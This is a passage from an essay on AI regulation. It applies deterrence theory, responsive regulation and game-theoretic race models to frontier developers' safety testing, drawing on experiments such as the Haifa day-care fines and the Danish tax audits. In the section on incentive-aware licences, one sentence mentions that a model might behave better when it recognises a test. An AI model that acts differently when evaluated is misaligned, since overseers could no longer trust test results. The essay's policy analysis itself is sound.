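They also argue that a few selfish people can make the rest behave selfishly. In their two-player example, a player gains only $1 by exploiting a cooperative partner but saves $20 by refusing to cooperate with a selfish one. Players who care a little about each other, valuing a dollar in the other's pocket at ten cents, will cooperate only if they expect about nine in ten of the people they meet to do the same. A developer that would happily wait if its rivals waited is in a similar position, so a penalty aimed at the worst company also reassures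 the others.

### What happens to decent people under rules for knaves

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known reply to Holmes in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that most people treat the law as a standard, not as a list of penalties to weigh. They use it to decide what they ought to do, and they criticise themselves and others for breaking it. Holmes's focus on the bad man leaves out people who ask what the law requires so that they can do it. Hart also distinguished a fine from a tax of the same size, because a fine marks the act as an offence.

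Someone writing rules for knaves can accept that all this describes most people and still ask what a company will do if it doesn't share the standard. But Hart's point affects the cost of enforcement. Inspectors can cover an industry only because most companies obey most rules when nobody is watching, so if a law led companies to think like the bad man, enforcing it would take far more inspectors.

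The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1996), worries that rules designed for the worst people can make others behave worse. Jordi Tena-Sánchez, in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design which Promote Compliance* (2011), explains how. A reader in a public library doesn't normally consider whether she could get away with stealing a book. A large new penalty or reward can make people start weighing an act they had ruled out. An employee who must watch the clock under threat of punishment also learns where the gaps in supervision are. Harsh penalties give people the impression that others are cheating, and they may drive conscientious people out of the field. If safety managers at AI companies faced prison for honest mistakes, the careful ones might be the first to resign.

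Economists call the weakening of moral motives "crowding out," and experiments have found it in some settings but not in others. *In defense of knavish constitutions* rejects Pettit's worry, at least for politicians. It argues that politics makes people knavish under any constitution, and that strict constraints cultivate virtue better than loose ones. Something similar seems plausible for companies, because a manager who wants to delay a release can defend the delay to her investors more easily if the law requires it.

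Pettit would screen first, by choosing who makes a decision and which options they have, and only then add sanctions. Courts screen when they let the parties reject a juror who has a stake in the case, so nobody has to watch that juror for bias. An AI company could similarly bar anyone whose bonus depends on the launch date from the decision to launch. Screening can also add options, such as a way for testers to report directly to the regulator. The sanctions should not treat ordinary people as suspects, but the regulator should keep some in reserve that are harsh enough for real knaves.

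Brennan returned to this problem with Alan Hamlin in *Economizing on virtue* (1995), which uses a simple model to explore the widespread idea that institutions which rely less on virtue end up destroying it. Economising on virtue means relying on it less while still planning to have some. Their later chapter on the same theme opens with a passage from *The Federalist 57* in which Madison puts choosing wise and virtuous rulers first and taking precautions to keep them virtuous second. For AI, this would mean using fines wherever an inspector can see a breach, and appealing to conscience only for the decisions that an inspector can't judge.

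### Responsive regulation

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, turns this mixture of trust and threat into a method for regulators. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that laws shouldn't be written only for Holmes's bad man. Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and accompanying inspectors, and he found nursing homes that agreed to costly improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. When he asked why, managers gave answers like "because it is the law". He also often heard managers express good intentions that nobody acted on, and his data can't show how common either kind of manager is.

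The method, as Braithwaite set it out in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990), starts with persuasion. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes. If the company still refuses to comply, the regulator suspends its licence or shuts the plant, and finally revokes the licence. Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid, wide at the bottom because most cases should end there. The regulator cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies again.

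Persuasion comes first partly because it takes fewer resources than punishment. Braithwaite observed that a mining inspectorate that punishes at every opportunity will spend more time in court than in mines. Persuasion also avoids insulting companies that meant to comply.

The polite request at the bottom works because harsher penalties are available above it. A selfish company may as well agree at the start, since it can see that refusing will bring increasingly harsh penalties, and a decent company can see that its rivals won't get away with refusing. Chester Bowles, who worked at the American price-control office during the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably obey, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. These are one official's impressions, but if he was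 roughly right, harsh penalties matter most for their effect on companies that never incur them.

Regulators also need the middle steps. A regulator whose only penalty is taking a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, because the public won't accept it for an ordinary offence, and the station knows this. A government that could only shut down a frontier developer would have the same problem, since thousands of businesses would lose a tool they use every day.

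Braithwaite found some support for his theory in a study of 96 Australian regulators. One group had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or halting production on oil rigs, and hardly ever used them. The study couldn't measure whether these agencies achieved more than others, and he called his conclusions tentative.

AI fits the pyramid awkwardly. Braithwaite recommends persuasion especially for industries, like AI, where the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. But Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky, whose work Tena-Sánchez reviews, argue that climbing step by step is a bad strategy when a breach could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, and Braithwaite accepts that it can be. Starting with persuasion is little use if criminals will have copied the model before the regulator can issue a warning. For such cases, Gunningham and Grabosky suggest using several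 measures at once. They also recommend a buffer zone, so that regulators are alerted well before any harm occurs. In AI, the escalation could begin when a model shows the first signs of a dangerous ability, which leaves time for a few steps of the pyramid before anyone releases it.

### When the company does the measuring

An alarm of this kind usually depends on tests that the developer runs on its own model. Tena-Sánchez points out that people who comply only because of penalties and rewards will cheat whenever they think nobody will notice, and that they nearly always have some chance to. AI developers have unusually good chances to cheat, because a company can miss a danger without lying.

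Suppose a law says that a developer must wait six weeks and add safeguards if it finds that its model can break into hospital networks. Whether the tests reveal this ability depends on how hard the testers try. They can ask the model a few questions, or spend weeks giving it better tools and instructions and training it further on the task. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability. If the company finds it, it must wait alone, which costs it $1 billion. All the figures are again invented.

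| | Light search | Thorough search |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the search | $1 million | $20 million |
| Chance of finding the ability if it is there | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of having to wait | 15% | 45% |
| Expected cost of waiting | $150 million | $450 million |
| Total expected cost | $151 million | $470 million |
| Chance of releasing a model with the ability undetected | 35% | 5% |

The light search saves the company $319 million and makes an undetected danger seven times as likely. The company can then truthfully report that it tested the model and found nothing. Fear of lawsuits or a ruined reputation would reduce the temptation, but perhaps not by enough. Anthropic has faced a version of this incentive under its own safety framework, which tied costly safeguards to thresholds that the company itself measured.

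The regulator could fine any company whose model later turns out to have the ability. If half of the missed cases are discovered, a fine of about $2.1 billion would make the thorough search the cheaper choice. This is the best answer for someone who wants to rely on self-interest alone, and it would probably do some good. But the regulator could impose the fine only after the release, when the hospitals may already have suffered, and the fine works only if the company can pay it. It would also punish a developer that searched thoroughly and still missed the ability. To spare that developer, the regulator would have to tell an honest search from a half-hearted one. Requiring a minimum budget wouldn't solve this, because a company can spend $20 million on tests that its own engineers don't expect to work.

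Outside evaluators reduce the problem. Suppose they search independently and find the ability 60 percent of the time when it is there. The developer then saves only $139 million from a light search, down from $319 million, because the evaluators may find the ability anyway. After a light search, the chance of releasing a model with the ability undetected falls from 35 percent to 14 percent. But a developer that searches thoroughly still gives up that $139 million, and the fine needed to offset it rises slightly, to about $2.3 billion, because the evaluators catch many of the cases that would otherwise have led to a fine. If the evaluators depend on the company's staff to tell them where to look, they will find less when the staff are unhelpful.

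The law could instead base the delay on something the regulator can measure, such as the computing power used to train the model. A light search would then save the company only the $19 million difference in testing costs. But the rule would also delay harmless models, which makes it the expensive kind of rule that the argument from unequal errors supports least.

A rule that depends on a company's own tests needs some good faith from the people who run them, and the regulator can make that good faith easier or harder. If every finding makes prosecution more likely, the company's lawyers will advise the testers not to look for dangers. Braithwaite's approach suggests treating companies leniently when they report a danger and reserving harsh penalties for those that hide one. Even then, a finding can hurt the company's business, because it must delay releasing a model that can break into hospitals'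 computer systems.

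## Formal models of when compliance pays

A developer that compares the costs of a light search and a thorough one is treating compliance as a business decision. Economists have built general models of such decisions, usually for companies that care only about profit.

### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker gave this approach its modern form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), where he assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain by it. For a company that cares only about its average profit, the reasoning is short. Call the gain from breaking a rule g, the penalty F, and the chance that the company ends up paying it p. Breaking the rule earns the company g − p × F on average, and obeying earns it nothing extra. The company therefore complies when

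p × F ≥ g

Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by skipping required tests and has a 25 percent chance of being penalized for it. The penalty must be at least $8 billion ($2 billion ÷ 0.25) to make skipping the tests unprofitable. That is nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and more than most AI laws let a regulator charge.

A 25 percent chance that a company pays for a breach is plausible, because regulators have to succeed at several steps first. If inspectors notice half of all breaches, prove seven in ten of those they notice, and win seven in ten of the appeals, p is just under 25 percent. Delay also helps the company. If the case takes five years and the company can earn 10 percent a year on its money in the meantime, a penalty of $8 billion costs it about $5 billion in today's terms. The penalty would have to be nearly $13 billion to have the same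 effect as $8 billion paid immediately.

Becker pointed out that a government can inspect less and keep the expected penalty the same by raising the fine. Inspectors are expensive and a larger fine costs almost nothing to legislate, so a few inspections backed by enormous fines seem cheapest, but such fines may be too large to enforce. If the chance of punishment were 1 percent, the fine in this example would have to be $200 billion. Few developers could pay that, and a judge would probably balk at ordering it over a missed test.

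A regulator can also use a fine to charge a company for the harm and let it choose whether to comply, which is how Easterbrook and Fischel thought of penalties. If skipping the tests adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500 billion accident, the expected harm is $500 million. If the regulator collects a $2 billion fine a quarter of the time, the expected fine is also $500 million. A company that gains $2 billion by skipping the tests would skip them. This would be sensible if the $2 billion were new wealth, but it is bad if the company takes most of the money from its rivals.

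### Harm larger than the company

The legal economist Steven Shavell described a limit on payments for harm in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can't pay more than it owns, so any harm beyond that amount costs it nothing more.

Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets could spend $200 million on a precaution that removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500 billion accident. The precaution saves outsiders $500 million on average, so it is worth buying. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so the precaution saves the developer only $100 million on average, and it won't buy it. A developer with $2 billion in assets would save just $2 million. The poorest companies therefore have the least reason to be careful. Once a possible accident is large enough to bankrupt a company, making it ten times worse doesn't increase the owners' loss.

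The problem remains even if courts find every guilty company and order full payment. Lawmakers could make developers buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them. But insurers can run out of money too, and it is hard to see who would cover a $500 billion accident.

Punishing a developer for skipping the test works better than punishing it for the accident. The expected penalty then has to match the $2 billion the developer gains by skipping the test. With a 25 percent chance of being fined, an $8 billion fine is enough, whereas full compensation would take $500 billion. A developer with $100 billion can pay $8 billion, but one with only $5 billion can't. A 25 percent chance of losing everything costs the smaller developer $1.25 billion on average, which is less than it gains, so a regulator needs something other than a fine to deter it.

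### When the developer expects less harm than everyone else

A developer may also believe that its model is safer than it is. Suppose it puts the chance of the accident at 1 in 10,000 when the true figure is 1 in 1,000. Even with unlimited assets, it would expect the $200 million precaution to save it only $50 million.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build this optimism into a model with a single developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can sell its product to some or all of the public. A limited release tests the product, and a larger one is more likely to reveal how dangerous it is. In the second, the developer either releases the product to everyone or withdraws it.

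The harm from each extra user falls on the whole population, and the developer bears only one person's share of it. Society gains from a release when b, the product's value to a user, is at least (N + 1) × h, where h is the expected harm to each person from one more user and N is the number of people besides the developer. The developer, however, profits whenever b is at least h. In a large population, the developer would therefore release many products that do more harm than good.

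Charging the developer for the harm that actually occurs closes this gap completely if the developer expects as much harm as society does. A more optimistic developer expects to pay less and releases too readily, and one that is certain its product is safe ignores the charge. The regulator could instead charge in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm plus a correction for the developer's optimism. But the regulator can't see what the developer believes, and if it asks, every developer has a reason to say it is worried, because worried developers pay less.

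Guerreiro and colleagues find that requiring testing and approval works better than any simple tax on sales. When the danger is uncertain enough, the regulator limits the first release to a test of a certain size, then uses the results to decide whether to approve full release or order the developer to withdraw. This achieves the best possible outcome in the model whatever the developer believes. A tax can match it only by confiscating the revenue of any developer that makes the wrong choice, which is close to a ban.

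They also consider developers that can't pay more than their sales revenue, a version of Shavell's problem. Charges for actual harm then fail in both periods, even if the developer isn't optimistic, and charges in advance fail in the first. Approval still works, because a regulator can refuse permission to a company with no money. This is a strong argument for relying on approval instead of lawsuits for the worst accidents.

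The formal model fits the six-week delay less well. It assumes that society's estimate of the danger is correct, so it leaves out the possibility that a regulator that worries too much will block a useful product by mistake. It also assumes that withdrawing the product prevents all later harm, which isn't true of an AI model that criminals have copied. And its developers tend to test on too many members of the public, while the developer in the six-week example is tempted to test too little before release. Both temptations probably exist. Sam Altman, whom Guerreiro and colleagues quote, said in 2025 that the only appropriate way to address the risks was "to ship product and learn."

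### Two developers in a race

A developer's gain from breaking a rule also depends on what its rivals do. Suppose two developers each choose between being careful, which includes the six weeks of tests, and being fast. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars under three sets of invented figures. The last column shows how large the expected penalty for being fast must be to make being careful the better choice whatever the rival does.

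| Situation | Both careful | Both fast | One fast, one careful | Expected penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic race | 10 each | 6 each | 14 for the fast one, 4 for the careful one | More than 4 |
| Less to gain by cheating | 10 each | 6 each | 9 for the fast one, 4 for the careful one | More than 2 |
| Outsiders bear the harm | 10 each | 12 each, and outsiders lose 20 | 14 for the fast one, 4 for the careful one | More than 8 |

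The basic race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival is careful, a developer earns 14 by being fast and 10 by being careful. If the rival is fast, the developer earns 6 by being fast and 4 by being careful, a disadvantage like the one Anthropic feared when it revised its promise to pause. Being fast earns more in both cases, so both developers race and earn 6 each, although they would earn 10 each if both were careful.

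With an expected penalty of 5, speed earns 9 against a careful rival and 1 against a fast one, while care still earns 10 and 4. Both developers therefore choose care, earn 10 each, and never pay the penalty. Each earns 4 more than in the unregulated race, so neither sacrifices profit by complying.

A smaller penalty can leave the careful developer worse off than no penalty at all. If the expected penalty is 3, a developer that races earns 11 against a careful rival but only 3 against a racing one, so one developer races and the other is careful. The careful developer earns 4, less than the 6 it would have earned if both had raced without a rule. If the expected penalty is below 2, both still race and also pay fines.

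*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can skimp on safety to move faster, and the danger depends on how careful the winner was. In the model, having more teams or more hostility between them can increase the danger. Surprisingly, so can teams knowing more about each other's abilities. This complicates promises of mutual restraint, since each developer needs to see whether the others are keeping their word. Letting outsiders check safety work without revealing how advanced each company's models are might reduce the problem.

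Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied similar reasoning to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They listed five things that make developers more likely to cooperate. One is trust, and the other four correspond to numbers in the basic race: earning more when both are careful (the 10), losing less when a rival cheats (the 4), gaining less by cheating (the 14), and doing worse when everyone races (the 6).

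### When a promise is enough

Trust can't help in the basic race, because a developer that is certain its rival will be careful still earns more by being fast. Suppose instead that cheating against a careful rival earns only 9. This might happen if customers avoid a company that skipped its tests, or if the rival finds out and responds within days. Two careful developers then have no reason to cheat, because cheating would reduce their earnings from 10 to 9. If each commits to being careful as long as the other is, that is enough to keep both careful without any penalty.

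But each developer has to believe the other's promise. If the rival races, the careful developer earns 4 instead of the 6 it would have earned by racing too. On these figures, care has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that the rival keeps its promise is above two in three. An expected penalty for racing of slightly more than 2, about half of what the basic race requires, removes the need for trust. A fairly light law may therefore be enough for developers that mostly want to cooperate.

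A promise can also work with the original figures if the developers face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each promises to be careful until the other cheats, and to race from then on. A developer that cheats gains 4 once and loses 4 in every later round. It does at least as well by keeping the promise if all the later rounds together matter to it at least as much as the current one. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so there should be many rounds. But if a developer expects its next model to give it a permanent lead, the later rounds hardly matter to it, so the promise is least likely to hold when the race seems closest to being decided.

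### When the whole industry has to lose money

In the cases so far, the developers were better off when both were careful. In the last row of the table, racing earns them 12 each, and outsiders lose 20. Together the developers make 24 by racing and 20 by being careful, so they have no reason to agree to be careful. After subtracting the outsiders' loss, racing produces a net gain of 4, compared with 20 if both are careful.

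Here the law has to reduce the whole industry's profit. The expected penalty for racing must be above 8, because a developer that stays careful while its rival races earns 4 instead of 12. With a penalty between 4 and 8, each developer will be careful only if it expects the other to be. A large enough penalty leaves each company with 10 instead of 12. The industry gives up 4 in total to save outsiders 20, but under that penalty each company still earns more by obeying the law than by breaking it.

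Such a law is much harder to pass, however, because developers would be willing to spend up to 4 between them to block it when outsiders bear the harm. In the basic race, profit-seeking developers should ask for regulation. A developer that asks for binding rules on everyone may therefore think it is in something like the basic race, though it could also hope the rules will hurt smaller competitors.

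AI developers probably face both situations. An accident that frightened customers away from every developer would hurt them all, so they share an interest in preventing it. But a steady rise in fraud or attacks on hospitals might cost them very little.

### Developers and the companies that adapt their models

A developer can also leave safety work to its customers. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example into hospital software. The two agree how to split the revenue. The developer then pays to raise the model's safety to some level, and the specialist can pay to raise it further. Buyers pay more for a safer product, but each improvement costs more than the last. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company. A company can refuse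 to take part, but it can't break the rule.

In the simplest example, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. If the companies split revenue equally and there is no rule, the developer raises safety from 0 to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is lower than the level it already reaches. On the same equal split, the developer can now profit by stopping its safety work entirely. If it did this without the law, the specialist would stop at 0.25 and the developer would lose revenue. The law requires the specialist to do all the work up to 0.49, and it complies because this still leaves it a tiny profit. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the final product is less safe than before.

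The drop from 0.5 to 0.49 is small, but a weaker rule can lower safety further. If the companies split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, a fall of up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule reduces safety. If the companies can renegotiate the split, the developer in their example ends up with about 88 percent of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit.

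Stricter rules on both companies have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, the product becomes twice as safe as with no rule, and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Without a rule, both companies do too little, as in the basic race, because each pays for all of its own safety work but receives only half of the extra revenue. The law lets each company rely on the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues also found both effects when they simulated 49,686 games in which the companies could invest in performance as well.

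The later model in Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) doesn't show this backfiring. One developer sells access to competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The firms pay for accidents, which extra safety training makes rarer. Competition pushes the firms to invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's total profit. The developer may invest too little, because it collects only part of what its safety work is worth to the firms. It also invests more when it charges by subscription than by usage, which is a little worrying, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage charges.

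Minimum standards in Tsoy's model never reduce safety investment, whichever company they apply to. Tsoy attributes the different result in Laufer and colleagues' model to its simplified treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events may also matter. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies split the revenue before the developer does any safety work, so the developer can do less of it without losing its share. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests first and bargains afterwards, so safer AI earns it a higher fee. If the order does explain the difference, contracts that pay developers more for safer AI would make minimum standards less likely to reduce safety investment.

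In Tsoy's model, strict standards reduce profits, and very strict ones might persuade the agencies not to use AI or drive the developer out of the market. Subsidies for safety work avoid these effects but need public money. Neither model is much help in understanding catastrophes. Tsoy explicitly excludes them, and in the model by Laufer and colleagues, developers profit from safety only because buyers want it, so the calculation leaves out the hospital patients who never bought anything.

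### Rules that careless companies don't try to pass

A regulator could also try to give careless companies a reason to stay out of the market. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes licences that do this. A company pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on how its model performs in tests. The regulator sees only the model's outputs.

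Suppose the fee is $100 million and a company that passes can earn $1 billion from its licence. A careful company has a 90 percent chance of passing, so it expects to earn $900 million and enters. A careless one has a 5 percent chance, so it expects to earn $50 million, less than the fee, and stays away. For the fee to deter careless companies, their chance of passing must be no higher than the fee divided by the most a company can earn from a licence, which is 10 percent here. Because companies pay the fee before they can do any harm, deterrence doesn't depend on whether they could pay a fine later.

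Singh and colleagues prove that this works perfectly only under one main condition: any random mixture of failing models must also fail. Checklists often violate this condition. Suppose a regulator allows a model to give dangerous answers to at most 10 percent of questions about weapons and at most 10 percent of questions about hacking. One model gives dangerous answers to 2 percent of the weapons questions and 14 percent of the hacking questions, and another does the reverse, so both fail. But a company that sends each question to one of the two at random gives dangerous answers to 8 percent of each type, and passes without improving either model. The regulator can't distinguish this company from an honest one whose single model scores 8 percent on both, so it has to admit both companies or neither.

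Requiring a good average score would close this loophole, because mixing two models with bad averages can't produce a good average. But a model's excellent weapons results could then make up for its poor hacking results, which is probably the wrong trade-off if either failure could be catastrophic.

They tried the licences on two programs that sort photographs into land birds and waterbirds. In the training photographs, 95 percent of the waterbirds appeared against water, and one program often relied on the background as a shortcut. It never earned back its entry fee of 15, while a program trained to avoid the shortcut reached the maximum of 250. The method can therefore work when the fault is common and the right answer is known. It may be harder to apply to a frontier model, which might fail once in a million uses or behave better when it recognises a test. A developer that is too optimistic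 about passing might also pay the fee anyway.

### Imperfect enforcement and unmeasured danger

Most of these results assume that the regulator can enforce its rules and measure safety. How much each one depends on this varies.

| Conclusion | Does it need strong enforcement? | Does it need measurable safety? |
|---|---|---|
| A large enough fine makes compliance pay | Partly, since a bigger fine can make up for a low chance of punishment until the company runs out of money | Yes, to recognise a breach |
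| Liability deters too little when the harm exceeds a company's assets | No, it is true even with perfect courts | No |
| A penalty can end a race and leave both developers richer | Yes, since too small a penalty may slow only one of them | Yes, to tell careful from fast |
| Weak rules on specialists backfire, and strict rules on both companies help | Yes, because no company in the model can break a rule | Yes, as a single number |
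| Minimum standards raise safety investment | Yes, Tsoy assumes that enforcement is perfect | Yes |
| Testing and approval do better than charges for harm | Yes, the regulator must be able to stop a release | Yes, test results must be informative |
| Careless companies stay out of the market | Yes, against unlicensed sellers | Yes, the outputs must reveal the danger |

Weak enforcement doesn't always make a result worse. If the specialist could ignore its minimum with little penalty, the developer couldn't count on the specialist to do the safety work, and the minimum would probably backfire less. But strict rules would also help less, because neither company could rely on the other.

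Poor measurement does more damage, and a larger fine can't always make up for it. Suppose inspectors sometimes punish careful developers by mistake, and call the chance of this m. Obeying the rule then also has an expected cost, m × F, so only the difference between the two chances deters anyone, and the condition becomes

(p − m) × F ≥ g

With p at 25 percent and m at 5 percent, the $8 billion penalty must rise to $10 billion, and a careful developer loses an average of $500 million to mistaken penalties. If m is 15 percent, the penalty must be $20 billion, and the careful developer loses an average of $3 billion, which is more than a careless one gains by skipping the tests, and might well leave the market. If inspectors punish careful and careless developers equally often, no penalty is large enough to make testing pay, and raising it only increases careful developers' losses.

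## Experiments and field studies on penalties and willingness to comply

The calculations so far treat a penalty as a cost of breaking a rule. If penalties also crowd out moral motives, as Pettit feared, a developer could be less careful with a fine than without one. Economists have looked for this effect among parents and laboratory subjects, and other studies show how taxpayers, paper mills and factory auditors respond to enforcement.

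### A fine for late parents

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parent came late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pickups at all ten centres for four weeks in 1998. Six centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) for each child collected ten or more minutes late. These centres withdrew the fine after twelve weeks, and the researchers kept counting for another four.

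| Average late pickups per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness doubled after the fine was introduced and stayed high after it was removed. The fine was small compared with the 1,400 shekels a month that parents paid for each child and the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter charged. Even a small fine should deter a few people, but this one seems to have led more parents to come late.

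Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. One is that the fine turned the teacher's extra time from a favour into a service that parents could buy, and withdrawing the fine only made that service free. The other doesn't involve morality. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared that the centre would expel their child. They learned from the fine that the worst they faced was 10 shekels, and they had no reason to become afraid again when it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini say that they can't rule out either explanation.

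If the fine destroyed a moral motive, lawmakers should be wary of attaching fines to decisions that people make out of decency. If it removed a fear, the danger is a low maximum fine. A developer that hides a bad test result today can't be sure whether it risks a lawsuit, a criminal charge or a ban on the model. A law that set the penalty at $1 million and ruled out anything worse would reassure it. Under Braithwaite's pyramid, regulators avoid this mistake by always keeping harsher penalties in reserve.

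Another experiment that Gneezy and Rustichini describe gives some support to the moral explanation. They paid people 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Some also earned a bonus of a tenth of a shekel, 1 shekel or 3 shekels for each correct answer. Those offered a tenth of a shekel did worse than those offered no bonus. Fear can't explain that, but they may have felt insulted by such a low offer.

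The day-care result may not be very robust. The fine applied at only six centres, all in one part of one city. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the same situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. In their initial results, a fine reduced the lateness people expected of themselves and didn't change their moral view of lateness in the way Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. But people may predict their own behaviour badly, and few would admit that a fine would make them ruder. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

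### Distrust, and penalties that strengthen a motive

Supervision can also make people less cooperative. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld had pairs of people play a game for money. One player chose how much to give up, and the other received twice that amount. The recipient could first either impose a low minimum or trust the giver. Most givers gave less when their partner imposed a minimum, and most of those who gave less said they took it as a sign of distrust. The minimum did make selfish players give something when they would otherwise have given nothing. Whether it increased the recipient's earnings overall depended on how high it was.

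A legal minimum for safety testing might have a similar effect on testers who would have done more anyway. But it is probably less insulting than the minimum in the game, because a law applies to every developer.

Bowles and Polania-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed fifty experiments on how payments and penalties affect moral motives. They found that crowding out was common and that the opposite, which they call crowding in, also occurred but seemed rarer. A penalty that crowds out moral motives can backfire, as it did in Haifa, but often it just works less well than it would on purely selfish people. Suppose 60 of 100 companies obey a rule out of conscience, and a fine would bring that to 90 if consciences stayed the same. If the fine persuades 10 of the conscientious companies that breaking the rule is now just an expense, 80 will obey. The fine still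 helps, but it adds 20 compliant companies instead of 30.

The review lists four ways in which an incentive can change people's motives. It can reveal something about whoever imposed it, suggest what behaviour suits the situation, make people feel controlled, or gradually change what they care about. Some of these effects can also help the regulator. Bowles and Polania-Reyes argue that well-designed fines and subsidies do little to weaken moral motives and may even strengthen them. Hart's distinction between a fine and a tax probably matters here. If a law punishes a developer for hiding a dangerous test result, and lawmakers explain that concealment endangers strangers, a tester who wants to report the result has a better argument to make to her managers. A charge for each missed test, with no suggestion that missing one is wrong, might weaken her argument.

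### Audits in Denmark and fines for paper mills

Tax collectors would probably have noticed if threats commonly made honest people cheat. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. A randomly selected half received a thorough audit in the first year, and the other half received none. The next year, randomly chosen people in both halves got a letter threatening an audit.

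Employers, banks and other outsiders report most Danish income to the tax authority. In the working-paper version of the study, Kleven and colleagues used the first round of audits to estimate evasion at 0.3 percent for this income and 37 percent for income that only the taxpayer reported. Because outsiders reported 95 percent of all income, overall evasion was roughly 2 percent. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes this low figure more to outside reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

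Kleven and colleagues also found that people who had been audited declared more of their own income the following year, as did people who received a letter threatening an audit. Letters that stated a higher chance of an audit had a larger effect. Some honest taxpayers may have resented the letters and started to cheat, but too few did so to outweigh those who became more honest.

A developer's report on its own safety tests resembles income that only the taxpayer reports. The Danish figures are therefore a reason to be cautious about self-testing and to get information from outsiders where possible. A company that rents out computing power could tell the regulator how much a developer has used, much as a bank reports interest. But someone has to check whether a model can break into a hospital network, because no outsider learns that automatically.

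Evidence on companies comes from American paper mills. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found that in the year after a state fined a mill for water pollution, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill, apparently because their managers concluded that the regulator was serious. The fines were not random, so states becoming stricter in other ways might explain part of the fall. Most mills also stayed within their limits before any fine, so the fall represented a fairly small number of violations, though it is still a large effect for a single fine.

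Becker's formula shows why a fine can have this effect. A company has to guess its chance of being punished, and a fine against a competitor gives it a reason to guess higher. In the earlier example, an $8 billion penalty was enough to make a developer run its tests because it had a 25 percent chance of paying. Developers who put the chance at 10 percent would skip the tests unless the penalty was at least $20 billion. A fine against one of them could correct the others' guess. Because there are so few frontier developers, all of them would soon hear about the first fine, or about the regulator losing the case.

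### Staff with a conscience and shareholders without one

Parents in Haifa made their own decisions and felt any guilt themselves. Most shareholders of an AI developer will never hear about a few odd test runs, so they have little guilt for a fine to displace. The day-care fine was also less than 1 percent of a month's fees, while a penalty that deters a frontier developer may have to be billions of dollars. The paper mills are probably a better guide to how a board of directors responds to a large fine.

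The people who run the tests are more like the parents and the laboratory players. Many of them may have taken the job because they worry about dangerous AI, and outsiders can't easily tell how hard they are searching. If the law makes them account for every hour of testing, they may start to focus on logging hours instead of searching hard.

A lawmaker could respond by heavily penalizing the company and its senior managers, mainly for hiding or ignoring what the testers find, while leaving the testers free to decide how to test. This would fine the people motivated by profit without insulting those who already care. It seems sensible, but the studies here didn't test it, and their subjects didn't include AI developers. Staff who own shares may also think more like shareholders than this division assumes.

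### How Gujarat's pollution auditors learned to report the truth

A regulator can also bring in outside testers and change who pays them. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where a 1996 court order requires many of the dirtier plants to have an outside audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

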